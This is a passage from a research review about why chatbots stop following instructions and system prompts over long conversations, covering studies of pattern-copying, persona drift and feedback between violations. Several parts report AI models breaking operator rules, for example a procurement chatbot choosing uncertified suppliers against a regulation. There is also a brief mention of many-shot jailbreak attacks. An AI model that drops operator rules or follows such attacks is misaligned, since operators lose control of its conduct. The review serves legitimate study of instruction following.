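Reasoning before answering helped considerably in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% with fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% with full replies. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning reached 64% with fixed outputs and 92% with full replies. Its gain with fixed outputs is large, but the exact size is uncertain because the paper gives two averages for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, apparently for the same test. The average is 10% in the main results and 17% in the comparison with the reasoning version.

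Hermes-4's written reasoning shows several ways it fails to follow an instruction. In one conversation, the user had asked for Russian translations, but the history contained 43 French ones. The model noticed the conflict, wavered, and decided that the user had probably meant French. In another, it had to write "I hate being helpful" after eight replies with the opposite sentence. It concluded that the assistant was programmed to avoid negative statements, and copied the earlier replies. In a third, it correctly concluded that the answer should be "USA" and resolved to correct the earlier mistakes, but still wrote "EU."

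The researchers also asked all 13 models to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, only about 10 points better than always predicting the pattern, which the models followed in about 73% of these tests. Llama 3.3 70B predicted in only 14% of tests that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93%.

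Making a prediction also changed the answer that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's instruction-following rate fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. The request for a prediction mentions both behaviors, which reminds the model of the instruction. But the model's written prediction, usually that it will follow the pattern, also becomes part of the context. The stronger influence seems to depend on the model. Asking a chatbot whether it will keep its rules is therefore an unreliable test, and it can change whether the chatbot keeps them.

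### A worked example with odds

A simple calculation shows how a few replies could outweigh an explicit instruction. Suppose that a chatbot's next reply depends on which of two rules is in force, the one in the instruction or the one that its earlier replies seem to follow. At the start, the odds are 50 to 1 in favor of the instruction. Suppose also that a contrary reply is three times as likely if the pattern is in force as if the instruction is. Each contrary reply then divides the odds by three, and after n of them the probability that the instruction is in force is

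$$p_n = \frac{50/3^n}{1 + 50/3^n} = \frac{50}{50 + 3^n}$$

| Contrary turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the instruction | 98% | 94% | 85% | 65% | 38% | 17% | 6% |

If the chatbot follows each rule with the probability that the rule is in force, its N50 is 4. Doubling the starting odds to 100 to 1 only raises N50 to 5. Making each contrary reply less persuasive has a much larger effect. If each one divided the odds by 1.28 instead of 3, N50 would be 16, the value for Llama 3.1 70B with full replies. The compliance rate under the formula would then be above 97% after one turn and close to zero after fifty, which is roughly what Camassa and Shiller found for that model.

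The example fits other results less well. With fixed outputs, four models fell to 50% or below after a single contrary turn. If that turn divided their odds of compliance by three, they must have started at 3 to 1 at most, which seems low for a plain, unchallenged instruction. More likely, one contrary reply divides the odds for those models by much more than three.

GPT-5.2's results with full replies look nothing like the curve. Its average over all twelve history lengths was 57%, and its rate stayed above 50% until somewhere between 31 and 43 turns, so it must have averaged between about 58% and 68% over the ten shorter histories, with no steep fall from near 100%. A mixture of instructions that the model nearly always followed and others that it dropped almost at once could produce this, because an average over many instructions can decline gently even when the model switches abruptly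 on each one. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 49% with fixed outputs similarly combines instructions that it usually followed with others that it almost never did.

The main tests also involved no randomness, because the model always produced its most likely next token. In the example, such a model would follow the instruction every time at 65% and never at 38%. Intermediate rates must therefore come from differences between questions and instructions. When the researchers allowed random choices in tests of six models, the average rates moved by 15 points or less.

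Finally, the example treats each contrary reply as new evidence, but the tenth "EU" adds little information beyond the ninth. Its effect should be smaller, so a realistic curve would flatten as the history grows. Attacks that fill the context with examples of harmful compliance provide some support for this. According to Camassa and Shiller, the success of these attacks follows a power law in the number of examples, so each added example matters less than the one before.

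### Why a pattern can win

The calculation describes only behavior. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for that behavior, which could all be partly right, but none of the studies here examined a model's internal workings while an instruction competed with a run of contrary replies. The explanation that models infer which rule is in force has the most direct behavioral support. Evidence for the others comes from different situations or from the pattern of failures.

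#### Copying

Induction heads are attention heads that copy earlier text. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head finds what followed it last time and makes that more likely to come next. The same label opens every assistant message in a chat transcript, so if "EU" has followed that label ten times, an induction head will make "EU" more likely the next time the label appears, whatever the instruction requires.

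Camassa and Shiller propose that this is why repeated one-word replies are so hard to resist. The explanation fits the follow-up tests on Gemma and GPT-5.2. It also fits the case in which Hermes-4 reasoned its way to "USA" and then wrote "EU," since copying could act after the reasoning had ended. But they did not measure or disable any induction heads, so this is an interpretation of the models' behavior. Verbatim copying also can't explain why a model translates a new question into French because the earlier answers were French. The words differ each time, so the model must have picked up something more general.

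#### Separate routes for instructions and examples

That more general thing may be a representation of the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens inside a model when a prompt describes a task and when it only shows examples. For instance, a prompt can ask for the capital of a country, or it can list Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago and leave the model to infer the task.

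They used a method that extracts a "function vector," a set of numbers that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. To find one from examples, they first record the average output of every attention head while the model performs the task correctly. They then give the model a prompt with scrambled examples, such as countries paired with the wrong capitals, and replace the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. The causal effect of head $a$ is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

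$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{scrambled prompt},\ a \text{ set to its average}) - P(y \mid \text{scrambled prompt})$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 attention heads with the largest effects. Davidson and colleagues adapted the procedure to written instructions by replacing the scrambled examples with uninformative text. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor examples.

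The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and examples. The top 20 heads for each had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The vectors from instructions also worked much better in models that had gone through post-training, whereas models trained only to continue text can already learn from examples. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, although for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

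This is direct causal evidence that examples can influence a model by a route partly separate from the instruction's. It suggests that a model could restate a rule and still break it because the instruction remains active while the examples shift the output. But in these experiments the instruction and the examples always specified the same task. No test combined an instruction to produce Russian with examples in French, so the results do not show which would have more influence in a conflict, or why. The tasks also had short answers, and the models were small.

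*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines a different conflict, in which the system prompt restricts a behavior and the user wants it. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, and these identified which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. But equally accurate classifiers relied on different directions in the model's activity, so a classifier can be accurate without having found what the model uses to decide. The conflict was also between two explicit requests, whereas an earlier off-format reply only sets a bad example.

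#### Inferring which rule is in force

A model may also treat earlier replies as evidence about what the user wants. If a user asks for Russian, receives French 43 times and keeps asking questions without complaint, a person new to the conversation might also suspect that French is fine. In this explanation, the model understands the instruction but concludes that it no longer applies, much as in the odds example.

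Camassa and Shiller tested part of this idea with an alternative version of the instruction, in which the user explained that the earlier answers would be forced and that the forcing would stop at some point. Five of six models then followed the "USA" instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%. A forced answer is no evidence of what the user wants, so models that infer the user's wishes from earlier replies should improve with this explanation, while models that simply copy those replies should not.

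The test is inconclusive. The explanation ended by telling the model to take care to follow the instruction, and that emphasis alone could have helped. Llama 3.3 70B also fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute the drop to noise in a small sample, but it seems too large for chance with 15 trials at each history length. Because of this drop, the average gain across the six models was only eight points and not statistically significant.

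A more controlled test comes from Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They told the model Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as if it were another, inserted a single sentence, and then measured which word the model would use to complete a new sentence. Without the inserted sentence, the model applied the instruction. When "letter" was supposed to mean "mouse," the probability that a cat chased a tiny gray "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. (These are averages over 870 word pairs, with mouse and letter as the illustration.)

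An ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs then switched the model's preference back to "mouse." The inserted sentences had almost no effect when no instruction came before them. Sentences that used the word as the instruction required, such as one about a letter eating crumbs, also had little effect. So the effect came from the conflict between the sentence and the instruction.

One result is particularly hard to explain by copying. When the instruction was to treat "mouse" as meaning "letter," the correct way to finish a sentence about posting an envelope was "mouse." Adding an ordinary sentence about a mouse made that answer less likely, even though the added sentence contained the word. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the sentence reinforced the word's usual meaning. They tested only one model and used an inserted sentence rather than an earlier assistant reply, so the result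 supports inference in general more than any account of long chats.

IHEval's results also fit the inference explanation. Models complied better when the rule explicitly covered the whole conversation, which leaves less doubt about whether it still applies, and when the rule came after the bad reply, which leaves almost none. If inference is the main cause, models might also follow a system prompt more reliably than the user instructions in Camassa and Shiller's tests, because a user's silence is poor evidence that the developer has changed the rules, though this would only help a model that keeps track of who set which rule.

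Hermes-4's conclusion that the user had meant French is the most explicit sign of inference, but written reasoning does not always cause the answer that follows it. For example, the same model wrote "USA" in its reasoning and then answered "EU."

#### Leaving the assistant persona

Training gives a chatbot a default character, the helpful assistant, and some failures may occur when the model slips out of it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models by having each one play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and recording its average internal activity in each. They subtracted the average over the roles from the default assistant's activity and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

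The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end in chats about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI. When the researchers kept the activity from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful responses to prompts that assigned a dangerous role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability.

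Camassa and Shiller suggest that varied, natural replies may help a model follow instructions because they resemble the usual output of a helpful assistant, while a string of "EU" does not. This is plausible, but nobody measured the Assistant Axis in their conversations, and Lu and colleagues did not test off-format replies.

Some of their findings are evidence that earlier replies are not the main cause of this kind of drift. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends most on the latest user message, although that message also depends on the conversation so far. In a separate test, a harmful second reply was more likely when the first reply was further from the assistant end. But the instruction to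 play a role was still in the context, so the first reply may not have been the cause.

Llama 3.3 70B fits the persona explanation poorly. Of Lu and colleagues' three models, it took on another identity most readily when they pushed it away from the assistant end, yet it was the most resistant of Camassa and Shiller's thirteen to contrary fixed outputs. A model that easily leaves the assistant character can apparently still hold to its instructions.

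Many violations of a system prompt also stay within the assistant's character. A library chatbot that writes five cheerful lines where the rule allows two plain sentences may be acting more like a typical assistant than if it had complied. When a developer asks for a character such as Carlos the Duck, the model must leave its default persona and stay out of it to comply, so drifting back toward the helpful assistant would be a violation.

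## How one violation leads to the next

In the experiments with pre-written histories, the researchers chose how many earlier replies broke the rule. In an ordinary conversation, the model writes those replies itself, so each violation can make further violations more likely. How far compliance then falls depends largely on how often the model returns to following the rule after breaking it.

### The feedback loop

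The first violation can happen by chance. A model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so even a model that nearly always follows a rule will occasionally break it. An unusual question or a retrieved document can make a violation more likely.

A violation stays in the conversation history as an example for later replies, and nothing marks it as a mistake. In the IHEval tests, one such example lowered compliance by about 11 points on average. If the next reply also breaks the rule, the history contains two bad examples, which probably makes the third reply even more likely to break it.

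A user could interrupt this process by objecting, but users often can't see the system prompt. A library visitor who has never read the rule against emoji has no reason to complain when the assistant uses one.

### A two-state example

A simple invented model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that every reply either complies or violates, and that only the previous reply affects the next one. After a compliant reply, the chatbot violates 2% of the time. After a violation, it returns to compliance with probability $r$. If $v_t$ is the share of conversations with a violation at turn $t$, then

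$$v_{t+1} = 0.02\,(1 - v_t) + (1 - r)\,v_t$$

The first term counts new lapses, and the second counts violations that continue. The share stops changing when lapses and recoveries balance, which happens at

$$v^* = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + r}$$

If the chatbot recovers from a violation 40% of the time, about 5% of its replies violate the rule in the long run. If it recovers 5% of the time, about 29% do.

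| Turn | Violations if recovery is 40% | Violations if recovery is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 5% | 28% |

The two chatbots are equally reliable on a clean history, so testing only their first replies would not reveal a difference. But a lapse lasts an average of 2.5 replies for the first chatbot and 20 for the second.

Both columns level off because fixed probabilities always lead to a plateau. For violations to snowball, recovery would have to become rarer as they accumulate. Suppose the chance of recovery is 40% after one violation but halves with each further violation in a row, to 20%, 10% and so on. About 39% of lapses would then never end. Each compliant reply would carry a 0.8% risk of starting a permanent lapse, so the chatbot would stop complying for good after about 128 compliant replies on average, and the violation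 rate would climb towards 100% instead of 5%.

### Patterns that resemble a snowball

The chance of at least one violation grows with every turn, even if each reply is independent of the last. A chatbot that complies in 98% of its replies has a 64% chance of at least one violation in 50 turns. If a test fails the whole conversation for a single violation, pass rates will fall steeply as conversations get longer. This could be mistaken for one violation leading to the next, even though the fiftieth reply is as reliable as the first.

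Differences between conversations can also make it look as if one violation leads to the next. Imagine that a chatbot violates its prompt 1% of the time in half of its conversations, where the questions are easy, and 21% of the time in the other half, where they are hard. Suppose also that no reply influences any other. Across all the conversations, a violation would still follow about 20% of violations but only about 10% of compliant replies, because most violations occur in the hard conversations. Researchers therefore can't establish a feedback loop from logs of real chats alone. They have to change the earlier replies, or at least compare conversations that began identically.

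### Errors in a running total

The most thorough experiment of this kind, from Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), tested arithmetic. Models received a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. The main score measured whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later updates count as wrong.

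Nearly all the models got the first step right, but their accuracy on single turns declined as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

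Larger models handled long conversations better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of their context, and that another error is the likely continuation of a history with many errors.

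The right total changes at almost every turn, so the models aren't copying verbatim. They seem to have picked up something more general, such as carelessness. The result is therefore relevant to style and tone, which a chatbot can also continue without repeating particular words.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers. They suggest two possible causes: the software deletes earlier reasoning from the history, and reinforcement learning rewards models for succeeding at the task rather than for producing a likely continuation. Ordinary models still became less accurate as the errors increased, even when asked to reason step by step.

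A model's ability to recover from mistakes is also partly separate from its ability to avoid them. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models also recovered well even though they completed only moderately long chains. In the two-state example, these smaller models would lapse fairly often but have a high $r$.

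### Wrong turns that models don't correct

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models make on their own in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a math problem into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received everything at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message restored 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

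Splitting the instruction also made the results much less predictable. The same model with the same information could succeed in one run and fail badly in another. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. Splitting the instruction more than doubled this gap, to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%.

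A feedback loop would produce this pattern, because a small difference in an early reply would grow into a large difference in the outcome. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it even after the user had supplied the real details. The gap was still about 30 points when most of the randomness was removed from the models' choice of words. The researchers attribute this to small early variations that compound through the conversation.

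Much of the average loss may come from having to combine requirements from several messages, which would be difficult even without a wrong answer in the history. However, in one variant, a final message told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and listed every requirement again. Scores improved but stayed below the single-message level. Huang and colleagues also found that models recovered part of their accuracy on split-up math problems when their earlier replies were removed. Both results suggest that the wrong attempts themselves cause some of the loss.

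The reasoning models OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others here, unlike the Qwen3 thinking models in the arithmetic test. This may be because a model can recompute a sum without looking at its previous answers, whereas in these conversations it has to revise a solution as new details arrive. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

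A model may repeat a failed action even after an explicit notice that it failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied what happens when software records a failed tool call and its error message in the history. Given four candidate actions, six small models assigned the failed call a 6% probability before it appeared in the history and 54% afterwards. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment and found that the text of the call accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message made little difference in either direction. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but an off-format reply usually has no error message after it.

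A test with images shows that a model can accept a false assumption while it still has the correct information. In *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the user asks about a picture, slips a false assumption into the third question and builds on it in the next two. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62% at turn 1 and 11% at turn 5, then 74% at turn 6, when the user told it to look closely at the image again. Kimi K2.5 scored 65% at both turn 1 and turn 5. Each turn uses a different type of question, and the later ones are designed as traps, so the fall does not measure accumulation alone. The rebound is more informative because it shows that the models still had access to the image.

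### Carryover in real conversations

All of these errors occurred in conversations that researchers had designed. Huang and colleagues looked for similar problems in 150 real ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write a new reply at each of 729 points, with the original conversation up to that point as its history. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each reply wrongly carried something over from an earlier one, which the researchers call context pollution. It judged that this had happened in 104 replies (14.3%) and in 59 of the conversations (39.3%).

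| What carried over | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| An earlier assumption, story or task, despite a new instruction | 39 |
| Code that was wrong or in the wrong language | 30 |
| A false fact | 27 |
| Wordy reasoning or habits of style | 6 |
| A formula that no longer applied | 1 |

(The categories add up to 103, one short of the total.)

In one example from the study, a user had received code for one method of plotting data and asked to switch to another. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. In another example, a user asked a smaller model to reflect on some code, and it wrote a new version instead.

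To separate this from the effect of length, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three largest categories and replaced every earlier assistant reply with unrelated text of the same length. They used Wikipedia passages for most cases and random Python code for the coding ones. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the judge found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies. In one of them, the model apologized for its earlier messages because "they were unrelated garbage text."

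The result is strong evidence that length alone did not produce these errors, but the perfect score is partly true by definition, because a model can hardly carry over a false fact from a reply it never saw. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many cases would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. Some probably would have, since the judge's average confidence in the flagged cases was only about 75%.

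The prevalence figures measure how often something in an earlier reply carries over into a new one, not whether a first carryover leads to a second. The earlier replies came from the ChatGPT logs, not from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2's new replies were not added to the history. The study also did not test compliance with a system prompt. The six cases of repeated reasoning habits or style are the closest to a chatbot slipping into the wrong tone, but the filler test left them out. If style carries over at a similar rate elsewhere, it would affect fewer than one reply in a hundred, although these conversations generally had no fixed style for a reply to violate.

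### When the broken rule is in the system prompt

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested system-prompt compliance more directly by having twelve models act as a company's procurement chatbot. The system prompt mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000 from suppliers without an environmental certificate. An employee then asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The certified suppliers charged at least $5,200, and the others charged about $3,000. Choosing an uncertified supplier counted as a violation.

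After the chatbot answered, the employee asked a neutral question: "can you double-check that?" The researchers counted how many compliant first answers stayed compliant and how many violations turned into compliance. These are the results for the seven models with both figures, when the prompt described a small fine that inspectors were unlikely to impose:

| Model | Compliant after a compliant answer | Compliant after a violation |
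|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 25% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 14% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 90% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% |

Okamoto and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards compliance when challenged, because they nearly always keep compliant answers and their violations "frequently self-correct." The table supports the claim about violations less well than the claim about compliant answers. Only Kimi K2.5 corrected most of its violations, and the average for the seven models is 20%. Correction was more common in some other conditions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash corrected 71% of its violations when the fine was large.

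GLM 4.7 Flash only partly fits the paper's description of it as the exception, a model whose compliant answers erode while its violations persist. It abandoned compliant answers more often than most models. With a medium fine, it kept only 71% of them after the neutral question, the lowest figure of any model. But its violations were not unusually persistent, since it corrected 33% of them with the small fine, second only to Kimi K2.5, and 92% with the large one.

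The difference between the two columns is better evidence of the feedback loop than either column alone. Within each row, every conversation had the same system prompt, request and follow-up question, apart from the order of the suppliers. If the first answer had no influence on the second, the two percentages should be about equal, but they differ by 75 points on average. Because the models wrote these first answers themselves, this is unusually direct evidence that a model's own violation of a system-prompt rule makes another more likely, and equally good evidence that a compliant reply makes the next one more likely to comply.

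The difference probably overstates what would happen in a help-desk chat. The follow-up question concerned the same purchase, and a chatbot has more reason to stand by an earlier decision than to repeat the violation in a new case. A second, unrelated purchase would have been a better test. The samples were also small, with about 25 conversations per condition split between the two columns. This version of the prompt said only that the regulation existed and didn't order the chatbot to follow it, so a model could weigh it against other considerations.

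Kimi K2.5 recovered from violations less often when the employee had complained about a tight budget before the first answer. In trials with an additional instruction to obey the law whatever the user asks, its recovery rate fell from 50% to 20%. Okamoto and colleagues report a fall from 62% to 20%, but the 62% comes from trials without that instruction. The complaint hardly changed the recovery rates of Mistral and GLM. It was still in the history at the second turn, so it may have continued to push Kimi towards the cheaper supplier, regardless of its first answer.

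As with the images, the models had not lost the information they needed. When the employee said that the regulation required a certified supplier, the models changed between 67% and 100% of their violations in the small-fine condition. Correcting a model outright therefore tests a very different kind of recovery from asking it a neutral question. Most chatbot users do neither before asking their next question.

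### Plateau or snowball

Whether violations keep accumulating is a separate question from whether one makes the next more likely. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for a plateau. It compared each tested model with GPT-4.1 at every turn using $D_t$, a measure of how differently two models rate the possible next tokens, which is zero when they agree exactly. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns while the user pressed for a more conversational style. The divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily. It also stayed within a narrow range in simulated customer-service conversations.

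Dongre and colleagues explain this with a model in which something pulls the divergence back whenever it grows too large. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

When $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero at the equilibrium, $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimates were 15.5 for $a$ and −1.05 for $b$, which put the equilibrium at 14.8. The estimate of $b$ was negative for every model, and reminders of the goal lowered the estimated equilibrium for two of the three.

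But a slope near −1 is what unrelated numbers would produce. Moving $D_t$ to the other side gives

$$D_{t+1} = a + (1 + b)\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

and when $b$ is −1, the previous turn drops out altogether. Rolls of a die behave this way. A six tends to be followed by a lower number, although nothing pulls the die back. The two-state example has the same form, with a slope of −0.42 when recovery is 40% and −0.07 when it is 5%. Without reminders, the three fitted slopes were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. They don't suggest a lasting effect of one turn on the next, but they aren't evidence of a corrective force either.

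Measuring divergence from GPT-4.1 can miss the effect of earlier violations, because GPT-4.1 read the same conversation history as the tested model and the violations may have pushed both in the same direction. Divergence is also not necessarily a violation, since two models can follow the same rule in different words. Each fit appears to depend on only seven changes between eight turns. The results from Dongre and colleagues are reasonable evidence against runaway divergence in short conversations, but they provide little evidence about whether violations of a system prompt lead to more violations.

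StateTrack-Bench provides better evidence against a strong snowball effect, because Zhu and Yuan measured compliance directly and had the models generate their own earlier replies. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models failed 4% to 5% of the time at both turn 3 and turn 12. In the two-state example, the failure rate of a chatbot that recovered from only 5% of its violations would have risen from about 6% at turn 3 to 17% at turn 12. With a 40% recovery rate, it would have stayed between 4% and 5%, close to the observed rates. Either these models recover quickly or their violations have little influence on later replies, at least over twelve turns with a user who isn't pushing them to break the rule.

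Camassa and Shiller measured how often models followed an instruction after a run of replies that violated it. This is in effect a recovery rate, and for most models it fell as the run grew, which is the condition for violations to snowball. Once such a model has broken a rule a few times in a row, it may keep breaking it until something changes the context.

The histories in these studies contained no compliant replies, however. A chatbot that slips by chance has usually complied for a while first, and those earlier replies remain in the history as examples of the rule. One violation after twenty good replies should therefore do less damage than one at the start, though none of these studies tested this by varying when a format violation occurred. In the library example, the student's post arrived at turn 3, so the chatbot had given only two good replies before its first bad one.

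## How retrieved text and users' writing change the reply

The student's post could have caused that first bad reply through its style or its invitation to drop a party popper. Researchers have mostly studied imitated style and stray instructions separately, and have tested stray instructions far more directly. In both cases, the text is usually harmless and not planted by an attacker.

### Convergence with the user

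People in conversation tend to speak more alike over time, which linguists call convergence. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers used about 2,700 dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written by learners of English. Each model read at least the first five turns of a dialogue and then took over one speaker's part. The 16 models were eight sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, each in two versions, one trained only to continue text and one also trained to follow instructions.

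The researchers compared each reply with the turn just before it. They looked at length, at nine classes of function words such as articles and pronouns, at repeated proper nouns and at the share of words that were new. The score for length is

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the reply and of the turn before it. Two turns of equal length score 1, and a 40-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.4.

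They then scored two alternatives in the same way: the person's original reply and a random turn from the same collection. Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 comparisons for each measure. The table shows how many of these found the model's reply significantly closer to the preceding turn than the alternative was.

| Measure | Closer than a random turn | Closer than the person's own reply |
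|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Words repeated from the preceding turn | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Proper nouns repeated from the preceding turn | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

Models often matched the other speaker more closely than people did. Versions trained to follow instructions generally matched the other speaker less closely than versions without that training, though they repeated more proper nouns. The paper's abstract also reports less matching in larger models than in smaller ones, but that difference was slight and not statistically significant.

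A high score doesn't always mean the model adapted. Suppose people's turns are 5, 10 or 20 words long, equally often. A reply whose length is drawn at random from those three scores 0.72 for length on average, while a model that always writes ten words scores 0.78. Blevins and colleagues found a similar problem with quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many." The largest Llama model without instruction training seemed to match people's use of quantifiers unusually well, at least partly because it used few of them and only 27% of the turns it was compared with contained one.

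Repeated words are harder to produce by accident, but they reflect the topic as much as the style. An answer about a printer will contain the word "printer" whatever its tone. The study also didn't measure capitals, emoji or politeness, which are closer to what a system prompt might regulate.

The same study also compared a model's first reply with all five earlier turns. The reply usually resembled the turns of the speaker the model was replacing more than those of the other speaker, and people showed the same pattern. If this carries over to a chat, the assistant's own earlier messages should influence its style more than the user's messages do, which fits the strong effect of off-format replies.

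The prompt in this study only asked the models to continue the conversation, so they had no rule to break. The closest evidence with a system prompt is Li and colleagues' finding that older chatbots picked up their partners' tone.

### Tone in retrieved documents

A help-desk chatbot often has to explain documents in a different tone from the original. Fetching documents and adding them to a model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Kang and McCosker (2026) argue in *TA-RAG* (TA stands for "tone awareness") that RAG undermines rules about tone. Clinical guidelines, policies and textbooks all have styles that suited their original readers. Kang and McCosker argue that once such a document is in the prompt, its style shapes the reply before any instruction about tone, such as a request for empathy or plain language, can take effect.

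They give three examples. A chatbot that supports people with HIV may copy the phrase "HIV patient" from a clinical source, although community guidelines prefer "person living with HIV." A tutoring program may explain a subject to a beginner at the level of the advanced textbook it retrieved. A distressed person may get an answer in the flat, formal tone of a clinical guideline. All of these answers could be accurate and relevant, so they would pass the usual tests of RAG systems, which check whether an answer is faithful to the source and addresses the question.

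Kang and McCosker propose building tone into every stage of the process. The software would favor sources at the right reading level, mark unsuitable terms before the model reads a passage, and check the finished answer against the same requirements.

Kang and McCosker argue for these claims but ran no experiment to test them, and their examples are illustrations. They cite a 2023 survey of prompting methods and a 2025 paper on soft constraints to support the claim that retrieved text weakens instructions about tone.

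Their point about timing is also doubtful when the rule is in a system prompt. The system prompt usually comes before the document, and the model has both in its context before it starts its reply. The document's style could still compete with the rule and prevail, perhaps because the document is much longer than a one-line rule or closer to the reply, but not because it arrived first.

In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) found that retrieved text had little effect on style. Deng tried to make a model, Qwen3-4B, write like each of 50 short-story writers, either by putting five retrieved passages of the writer's earlier work into the prompt or by training a small set of extra weights on that earlier work. Deng then measured how probable the model found other text by the same writer. Compared with a model that had none of the writer's earlier work, retrieval raised the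 average log-probability of a token by 0.060, making each token about 6% more probable on average, while training raised it by 0.473, or about 60%.

A single forum post might still override a system prompt, even though Deng found that five passages barely move a model towards their author's style. Deng scored text that the author had already written, not replies that the model wrote, and didn't test a rule about tone. An average over all tokens can also hide a visible change. If the whole gain from retrieval fell on one token in twenty, such as an author's favorite words and punctuation, each of those tokens would become about 3.3 times as probable. Training's advantage over retrieval also depends on the model, and fell from 0.413 to 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B.

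None of the studies discussed here changes only a document's style, keeping its facts the same, to test whether a chatbot still obeys a system prompt that fixes the tone. FollowRAG, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models could follow general instructions while answering from retrieved documents, but it was not designed to vary the documents' style. Camassa and Shiller set a formal persona against casual, emoji-filled text, but that text consisted of earlier assistant replies. It is therefore unknown how often a document's style alone makes a chatbot break its rules.

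### Phrases that read like commands

Retrieved text often contains instructions written for someone else, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that measures how well models ignore these instructions.

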